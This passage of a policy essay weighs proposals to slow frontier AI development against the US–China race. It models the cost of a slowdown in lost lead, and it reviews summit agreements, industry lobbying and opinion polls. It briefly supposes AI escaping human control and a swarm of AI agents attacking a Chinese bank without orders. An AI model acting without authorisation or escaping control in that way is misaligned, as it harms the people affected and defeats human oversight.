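2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

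Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn from them how dangerous models might behave. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

### Who agreed and who refused

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly agreed by that night, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (2026). Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, which sold chips to most of them, had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier. Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would accept them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He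 also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing.

The companies wanted a joint slowdown because each feared that the others would take advantage if it slowed alone. Martin describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, made worse by investors, who sold AI shares that week. The companies also need government help because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Trump refused, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also telephoned Huang, who was speaking on stage and put the call on loudspeaker. Trump told the audience that nothing Amodei had said would stop American progress. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American discussion as "fear-mongering" the same day.

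Some critics distrusted the proposal because of who had made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unrestrained commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied equally to all companies would help the leading company stay ahead. This is a good reason to let a public authority set the pace instead of the companies, but a weaker reason to reject pacing, because employees and competitors with different interests had asked for much the same thing.

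### Why China is the toughest dilemma

Amodei calls China the toughest dilemma for his plan. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, he expects one of two outcomes. The Chinese projects might take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid and lose control of their AI, or they might keep control of it and use it, for example in drones, to dominate the democracies militarily.

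Amodei had explained the same reasoning in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk. If America were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its systems safe. If the two countries were level, America would have to fear both unsafe Chinese AI and Chinese domination, and would have no good options. He thought America could stay ahead by speeding up or by slowing China down, and he preferred export controls because they slowed China down.

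In his September essay, he therefore called for both a slowdown and tighter controls on chips. The controls would lengthen the American lead, and the slowdown would use part of that lead for safety work.

Chinese commentators objected to the combination. Xiang Ligang, who writes about technology policy, said that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). China's commerce ministry treated the essay as further proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI", although Amodei does not speak for the government and Trump had rejected his plan. Xiang's objection is still reasonable, because a government that agreed to limit its pace of AI development while its rival kept tightening chip controls might stay behind permanently.

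Bauschard accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei leaves the word "lead" too vague. He argues that a better test score does not by itself produce drones, which also require factories, minerals and trained soldiers. He also says the essay contradicts itself, because Amodei warns that advanced AI may escape human control but then assumes it will obey the Chinese government. This criticism is only partly fair, since Amodei's first fear about China is that its developers will lose control of it.

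### What a slowdown would cost

Suppose the leader is *g* months ahead and its rival keeps advancing at the leader's full speed. If the leader runs at a fraction *p* of full speed for *T* months, it makes *pT* months of progress and loses (1 − *p*)*T* months of its lead. At half speed for six months, it loses (1 − 0.5) × 6 = 3 months. The lead is gone when *T* reaches *g* ÷ (1 − *p*).

The best Chinese models are about three to seven months behind, depending on the task. The table applies the formula to both ends of that range.

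| America alone runs at | Lead lost | If it was 3 months ahead | If it was 7 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarter speed for 6 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months ahead | 5.5 months ahead |
| Half speed for 6 months | 3 months | Level | 4 months ahead |
| Half speed for 12 months | 6 months | 3 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| A complete stop for 12 months | 12 months | 9 months behind | 5 months behind |

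On these assumptions, the time gained for safety research always equals the lead given up. A company at half speed takes two years to do one year's work, so safety researchers gain a year and the company loses a year of its lead. A company at three-quarter speed would take four years to do three years' work, with the same gain and loss.

Amodei wants an extra year or two. To slow down alone for that long and still be level with China at the end, America would need a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic thinks America could build a lead of that size by stopping smuggling, offshore training and distillation, but America does not have one now. If China's speed is independent of America's, claim 3 is correct about a slowdown of the length Amodei wants.

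### If China's speed depends on America's

Chinese companies learn from American models and research, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the Americans did. Suppose America works at a fraction *p* of its normal speed for *T* months, and let *b* be the share of China's progress that comes from following America. If that share slows along with America and the rest continues as before, China's speed is (1 − *b*) + *bp*, and America loses (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)*T* months of its lead. When *b* is one half, six months at half speed shortens the lead by 1.5 months instead of three. When *b* is 1, the lead doesn't shrink, because China can advance only as fast as the country it is copying.

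Parrack estimates that a leading American company does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart, which allows a rough guess at *b*. If Chinese companies relied entirely on their own research, they would advance at about 53% of the American speed (1 ÷ 1.9) and fall nearly half a month further behind every month. The gap between published models has not grown that quickly, so following the leader may account for the other 47% of China's progress. With *b* at 0.47, America's lead would shrink by about 1.6 months if it worked at half speed for six months.

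This is probably too low for a short slowdown. A Chinese company three months behind could continue at nearly full speed until it had copied those three months of American progress. Its own research may also be faster than we would expect from its compute.

China could also respond by speeding up. If an American slowdown persuaded Beijing to pool its chips for one large project, and Chinese progress became 20% faster, six months at half speed would shrink America's lead by 4.2 months. China might also slow down for its own reasons. Singer thinks its opposition to pacing may change if its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If both countries ran at half speed, the gap would stay the same and both would gain time for safety work.

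### The case that America can afford it

In an October article published by the research organisation Forethought, Parrack assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it would damage national security. He considers a form of pacing that would limit companies' research compute but let them keep selling and using AI. He argues that America's real advantage is its ninefold lead in compute, which China would need years to overcome, rather than the gap of a few months between the two countries' best models.

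If a leading American company has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival, and both normally devote the same share to research, the American company could match its rival's research compute with 29% of its own and use the rest for safety and security. If it kept 57% for research, it would have twice its rival's research compute and, if research speed grows with the square root of compute, would work about 1.4 times as fast.

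America would also have far more compute left for everything else. If China has 1 unit of compute and America has 9, and China puts half of its compute into research, China has 0.5 left to run AI in its economy and army. If one American project uses the same amount for research, America has 8.5 left, or 17 times as much. If four American companies each match the Chinese effort, America has 7 left, which is still 14 times as much.

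Parrack adds that racing is not always faster. Forced pauses in training and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slower company might avoid some of these setbacks and would have time to protect its models against theft, which could eliminate the American lead overnight.

The weakness in this argument is that American companies already have the compute advantage, and even at full speed it has not increased their lead. If they reduced their research to the Chinese level while Chinese companies kept learning from them, China would gradually catch up. With the rough value of *b* above, America would lose about a quarter of a month of its lead every month, so a three-month lead would last about a year. During that year, safety researchers would gain five to six extra months, which is substantial but less than Amodei wants.

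Parrack also considers three ways in which the compute advantage might fail to protect America:

- **China pools its compute and America cannot.** If four American companies shared their country's compute equally, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project that used everything China had. But a Chinese project that served no customers could put all of its chips into research, while an American company that put in half would have only about 1.1 times as many. Pooling could therefore remove most of the advantage that each American company has. It would also leave China with little compute for the adoption its government wants, and other countries would probably notice so many chips in one place.
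- **Export controls fail after America slows down.** If Chinese companies tripled their compute through purchases, smuggling or renting, the leading American company's advantage would fall from 3.5 times to less than 1.2. Its research would be only about 8% faster at full speed, and it would have almost no room to slow down. The argument for pacing thus depends on the chip controls, or on China agreeing to slow down too.
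- **America loses its lead by accident.** A government that thought it was seven months ahead might spend four months of its lead and find that it had been only three months ahead. If the limit applied to the use of chips and not to their purchase, American companies could return to full speed quickly. At 1.9 times the Chinese research speed, a company one month behind would need a little over a month to catch up. That might be too late if China's AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly or had already given its army a decisive advantage.

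### The case that any slowdown helps China

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) calls slowing down "painful self-sabotage". He thinks a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by producing the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, so a law requiring companies to be able to withdraw dangerous models could make it impossible to publish powerful open-weight models. China already leads in open-weight models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months, and companies in developing countries are building on Chinese AI.

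Some safety rules do have this drawback, but a slowdown at the frontier need not. A limit only on models that advance the frontier would not have affected Amazon's Ergo, which is about six months behind, and could even help American open models catch up.

Leavy's argument about superintelligence is stronger. America's lead is short and hard to measure, and politicians who had agreed to a slowdown might be reluctant to end it in time. Amodei accepts the basic point, so he would slow development only by the length of the lead. But losing a few weeks or months matters greatly only if claim 2 is also true and the first country to reach superintelligence gains a lasting advantage. It also matters less if hurrying makes the winner likely to lose control of the system it builds.

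The US government has itself delayed American models. According to Parekh, after the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company's best models stayed off the market for twenty days, and the government then limited access to OpenAI's too. Justin Bullock's account of the Fable 5 order supports the claim about Anthropic, but the claim about OpenAI comes only from Parekh's newsletter. China did not take the lead afterwards, but this is only weak evidence that slowing is safe, because the government mainly restricted the use of finished models and the companies could continue to develop new ones.

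Some members of Congress want to go much further than a slowdown. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise existing AI. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

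If America alone stopped and China continued at full speed, China would close America's lead in three to seven months. Claim 3 is most convincing against a unilateral ban like this one. A supporter of the ban could answer that America would lose little by being second to build something uncontrollable, but America would then have to persuade China not to build it either.

### What Anthropic has slowed so far

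On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not start the main training of its next models until January, at least six weeks later than planned. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and more than 100 others were about to follow. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in an industry where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

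Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on better models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency extend the period.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would delay two milestones. His figures are the middle estimates of very wide ranges. The figures for waiting periods assume that companies keep applying the waiting periods as AI speeds up its own development.

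| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, Lifland's model predicts that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A delay can therefore hurt one company but hardly affect the national lead, particularly while OpenAI and Google keep working at full speed.

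The proposed law would be a much more serious test. If it delayed American companies by two months and China did not slow down, it would use up most of a three-month lead. The later milestone could erase a three-month lead entirely, though not necessarily a seven-month one.

Lifland thinks even this is too little. He expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead, so a deal with China is probably necessary. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, America would resume work, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. By a simple calculation, a one-month pause for negotiations would shorten America's lead by one month. America could accept that loss, but the shrinking lead would give China a reason to prolong the talks.

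Amodei rejects a pause by America alone. On 6 December he said he would support a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", but thought one was very unlikely to be achieved and even less likely to last long, according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). He still thought governments should try. A week earlier, in his second essay, he had called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", so he had become more open to one, at least on these terms.

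He considers another outcome more realistic, in which democracies slow their own companies and use export controls and better security to constrain China's, while the Communist Party limits AI at home for fear of losing power (AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026)). This would not require a treaty or trust. But China's leaders might decide they could better protect their power by building the most capable AI themselves.

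The Chinese foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected a pause when asked about his comments on 8 December. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, called for a global framework to keep AI "safe, reliable and under control" but did not commit China to any action. Her reply was friendlier than the ministry's in September.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026. Before the September meeting, Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told Forlini that an agreement on AI safety was "a long way" off. The two governments had not settled basic matters such as the role of the state, which models to test, or how to test them.

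At the end of their three-day summit in Washington that month, the two governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on communications between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

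The incident channel could be useful if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank without orders. A quick call might stop China from treating the attack as an act of war. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would have to tell the other. A government could hide an embarrassing accident without clearly breaking the agreement.

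In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". This extended a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

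Neither country can easily check whether the other is complying. An inspector could examine a drone and still not know whether its software would wait for an order in a war, because an engineer could change the software after the inspection. The term "major" is also undefined. An officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour on a computer's advice is only formally involved.

The United States and China can clearly reach some agreements despite their rivalry. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that American companies had to keep their lead. He saw no conflict between keeping that lead and requiring a human in military decisions, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". None of the published agreements requires either country to develop AI more slowly, so the meetings have not shown whether the two governments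 would give up an advantage.

The Cold War followed a similar order. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. By then each could count the other's launch sites from space. Amodei cites the missile treaties as a model because they limited the danger while leaving each country able to deter the other.

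He ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest to reach. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement harder still. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". If both countries slowed equally, their relative positions would not change.

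It would be difficult to prove that both countries had slowed. Satellites can reveal a large data centre and roughly how much power its chips use, but not whether the chips are being used to serve customers or to develop the next model. A limit on the total number of chips would be easier to check than a limit on research, but it would restrict the ordinary uses of AI that both governments want. Inspectors inside the companies could see much more. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that a White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the American industry. China has made no comparable public commitment to let outsiders into its laboratories.

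## Who promotes the race argument and whether it persuades

Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown in September 2026. He might have rejected it anyway, because he had opposed AI regulation since his first day back in office and rising AI shares were helping the economy before an election. Politicians may act on the race argument, or use it to defend decisions they made for other reasons. Their speeches would sound the same either way, but better evidence about China would change their minds only if the argument had persuaded them.

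### Companies and the race argument since 2017

Technology companies were using the argument by 2017, the year China published its national AI plan. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch", and there is still no public evidence of such a project. OpenAI eventually raised billions from investors instead, including $13 billion from Microsoft.

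Mark Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors in 2018. Two years earlier, when Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square.

The argument gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". It asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the armed forces and AI companies, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both cited China in calling for more military spending on AI, won large defence contracts during this period.

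*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to rivalry between countries. By May 2025, both parties were using the argument. Abiri quotes a hearing that month at which Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Cruz then led the effort to freeze state AI laws, and Cantwell fought it, because they disagreed about claim 3, that domestic rules would make America lose the race.

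OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times. The company wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, and it cited the need to beat China in every proposal. Because OpenAI gave the same reason for all of them, that reason doesn't explain much about why it made any particular one. Trump's Action Plan that July included faster construction and more government use of AI, but not looser copyright limits.

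Other companies have drawn different conclusions from the same rivalry. Nvidia says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", which means selling more chips. Anthropic wants to withhold chips from its Chinese competitors. The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race, and its chief executive warned that a patchwork of state laws would let China "surge ahead". Each conclusion suits the company's business interests, though Anthropic also supports safety rules that would cost it money.

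### Campaign money

In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry's agenda and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two committees, one for California and one for other states. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports both AI safety rules and export controls.

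Leading the Future backs candidates from both parties, so the number of seats each party won in November 2026 is weak evidence of whether its money worked. Committees also tend to support candidates who would probably have won anyway. Even if the spending clearly worked, that would not show that voters had accepted the race argument, because a committee can help a candidate win with advertisements about something else.

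Donations to Trump's inauguration fund are also weak evidence that technology companies bought his AI policy, though the donations may have bought them access. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million, together about 2.5% of the $239 million he raised.

Personal connections probably matter more. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before joining the White House, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. While Jacob Helberg was on the US-China commission, he told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He now has a senior post at the State Department and has advised Palantir's chief executive. These men may have brought the industry's views into government, but Trump may also have chosen them because he already agreed with those views.

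### The best case for real influence

The export controls of October 2022 are the best evidence that the race argument has led to a policy decision. Transformer, citing Wired, traces them to a small group of officials that included Jason Matheny, who had worked at Schmidt's commission, and Tarun Chhabra, who is now at Anthropic. The controls reduced American chipmakers' sales, so they are hard to explain as an attempt to please the industry as a whole.

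Biden's officials gave the same reason in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Axios reporters who wrote that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior officials came back to China. Officials are still trying to influence someone when they talk to reporters in private, but in public these officials mostly talked about ethics, false information and jobs, so they had little reason to invent a concern about China.

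The publication Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and a Georgetown University research centre, both of which Transformer names as influences on Biden's policy. Transformer therefore has some connection to the network it describes, though the disclosure makes its account easier to judge.

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America exaggerated in telling Transformer that in Washington people can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Congress twice refused to override state AI laws, although supporters of both attempts had invoked China. The argument seems to work better when officials can act without a vote and when the proposal targets China itself.

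### Whether its supporters are sincere

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race for global dominance largely a fiction and thinks the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies. He points out that many who promote the idea of a global race benefit from it through investments and looser rules. His strongest example may be Leopold Aschenbrenner, who started an investment fund shortly after publishing his essays on the race. The fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mainly buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies.

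But we would also expect Aschenbrenner to make these investments if he believed his own forecast, and a warning can be correct even when the person giving it profits from it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) thinks many investors and suppliers care mainly about profit, but she finds that Altman's and Amodei's early writings show a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all contest.

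People with a stake in the race argument can still be right about parts of it. Chinese executives who want AGI and say a chip shortage holds them back are not trying to help American lobbyists, so their statements support the claim that the companies are competing, whatever Altman's motives were in 2017. Sincere people can also be wrong, as many of the officials who feared a missile gap in 1958 were. A promoter's interests are a reason to check the evidence more carefully, but they don't show whether China is racing.

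### What happens when people read about an arms race

Survey experiments can test whether an argument persuades. Researchers show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare their answers, so any large difference probably comes from the messages.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment on this subject for the Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford University. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, and the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance. According to the center's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all participants first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between America and China was beginning. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read a short news article.

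| Article | Person it quoted | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| America should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | 27% less agreement with more military investment |
| The same risk, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking | Little |

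Respondents then considered two statements. The first was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. On average, respondents agreed weakly with both, and their answers to the two were almost unrelated.

The article about staying ahead of China did not make people noticeably more willing to invest. This is only weak evidence that the race argument fails to persuade, because the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. If that sentence had already persuaded people, the experiment could not have detected it. Measuring the effect of race wording would require another group that read about AI with no mention of a race.

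The one positive result also needs to be replicated. Musk and Hawking both warned of a catastrophic war, but only the article quoting Musk changed opinions. The researchers made six comparisons, testing each of three articles on two statements. If each comparison had a 5% chance of a false positive and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 26%.

Messages about other aspects of AI can change people's views on policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans. People who read positive messages about AI's effect on the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A similar experiment could test the race argument by comparing a message about falling behind China with one that doesn't mention China.

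Political consultants have tested some messages about China, though less rigorously. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August 2026 in which conservatives and liberals reacted to arguments for and against AI safety rules. Some conservative men worried that if America restrained itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so the worry made them want rules for both countries rather than for neither. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is.

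### Polls on speed, rules and falling behind

Several polls have asked Americans to weigh rules against speed or leadership. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 poll that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness. In 2026 the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters specifically about losing the lead to China, and its head of product, Swartz, describes the poll in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Goddard (2026) summarises a Politico poll from September of that year in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a survey of 6,594 people, included workers' interests in the choice.

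| Poll | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, even if America might lose its lead to China | Majority for stricter rules |
| Goddard, September 2026 | Whether it is acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind in order to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Split |
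| Blue Rose Research, March 2026 | Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if this limits company profits, or help companies outcompete the world, even if they eliminate American jobs | 58% for workers, 20% for companies |

The Gallup result is especially credible because Schmidt's group had no obvious reason to want it. In the first three rows, support for caution seems to fall as the question makes the consequences of falling behind clearer. This is probably the best sign that the race argument persuades some people. But the polls used different samples and dates, and slowing down is a bigger step than keeping rules. A pollster could test the argument's effect by asking two random halves of one sample the same question, mentioning China in only one version.

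The Blue Rose question is a poor test because few people will choose a company that profits while eliminating their jobs. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, criticises the same report for presenting data selectively and for testing a political advertisement that said AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

Some polling suggests that the race argument can persuade. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, found that more Americans named Chinese leadership in AI than rapid American development as the greater danger to their safety. The group concluded that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions, but that only a minority wanted rapid development.

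Most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that, of 2,000 people surveyed in spring 2025, 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10. People who knew more about AI thought leadership more important, but they were no more worried about China leading. RAND takes this to mean that many of them want America to benefit from a promising technology, rather than simply to beat China.

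A larger survey, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), found less enthusiasm. Of the 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43% called American leadership extremely or very important, including 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats. More people thought China was ahead in AI (36%) than thought America was (12%), although the best Chinese models are three to seven months behind. This mistake should make voters more receptive to the race argument, but most still want more caution.

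In a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Republicans, 54% thought it was too fast. About eight in ten people said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In October 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that most voters wanted new AI regulations (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*).

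Voters also dislike preemption. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), only 16% of 1,007 likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress did. The institute also found that 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, but its description of the unregulated option covered who would be liable for crimes and did not mention China taking the lead. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much support for regulation would remain once voters heard the race argument.

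The polls suggest that Americans accept that the lead matters but mostly do not accept claim 3. Politicians have been able to ignore this because few people base their vote on AI. In a Blue Rose survey of 8,559 people in January 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in the previous year.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talking about an AI race carries risks separate from those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which cites their warning, argues that the story of a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely even if no race exists.

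Werner explains how claims of an AI race could start one. An American company tells Washington that whoever leads in AI will dominate the world. Chinese leaders hear this too and, if they believe it, have reason to speed up their own work or disrupt America's. American officials then take China's response as proof that the company was right, and both countries speed up further.

There is some evidence that American race language affects the debate in China. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published the Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Chinese scholars also studied the plan. Di's *China's AI Strategy*, whose subtitle borrows Mao's phrase about encircling the cities from the countryside, compares it with the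 global governance plan that China released in Shanghai that month.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's "addicted" remark reportedly helped turn Chinese officials against Nvidia's H20 chip. This made China more determined to use its own chips, but that is different from deciding to race for AGI.

The early history is harder to reconcile with the theory. The Carnegie Endowment traces China's 2017 AI plan to its own economic strategy, including the search for new sources of growth and the Made in China 2025 industrial programme. American fears of losing an AI race spread after the plan, so in this case the plan encouraged American race talk, rather than the reverse.

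The effect of American rhetoric on China is also hard to separate from the effect of American policy. China's huge effort to build its own chipmaking machines is easier to explain as a response to export controls than to speeches. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that American pressure shapes how China approaches AI, as does a much older belief that science can rescue the country from foreign aggression. Race talk has not prevented all cooperation, since Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel while their governments were still competing.

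The theory of a self-fulfilling race is therefore plausible but unproven. A Chinese budget or planning document would be better evidence if it cited American statements about dominance as a reason to pursue AGI. But a document written just after new American export controls could be a response to the controls rather than to the statements.

### How to tell whether the argument changed a decision

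The order of events can sometimes show that the race argument did not cause a decision. In January 2025 David Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model showed Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. But Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1, and the Republican platform had promised six months earlier to revoke it. R1's success gave Sacks a new defence of the decision but could not have caused it. The timing does not rule out that earlier worries about China influenced Trump.

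The race argument also cannot explain decisions that changed while the argument stayed the same. Trump lifted his ban on H20 sales after three months, for example, though his officials said throughout 2025 that America had to beat China. Lobbying by Nvidia, or a new view of which policy would win, explains the reversal better.

To show that the race argument changed a decision, a researcher would need records from before and after the official heard it. A memo recommending that a safety bill be signed, followed by a briefing about China and a veto, would be good evidence if nothing else important had changed in between. The public record of Newsom's veto of SB 1047 doesn't fit this pattern, because his main stated objection had nothing to do with China.

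An experiment with legislators would be better still. Researchers could send a briefing on an AI bill to two randomly chosen groups of state legislators, include a passage about China in only one group's version, and compare how the groups later vote. A large difference would show that the argument can change decisions about state law. It would show less about a president deciding whether to slow down the whole industry, because a president hears about China constantly and can't be put in a comparison group that doesn't.
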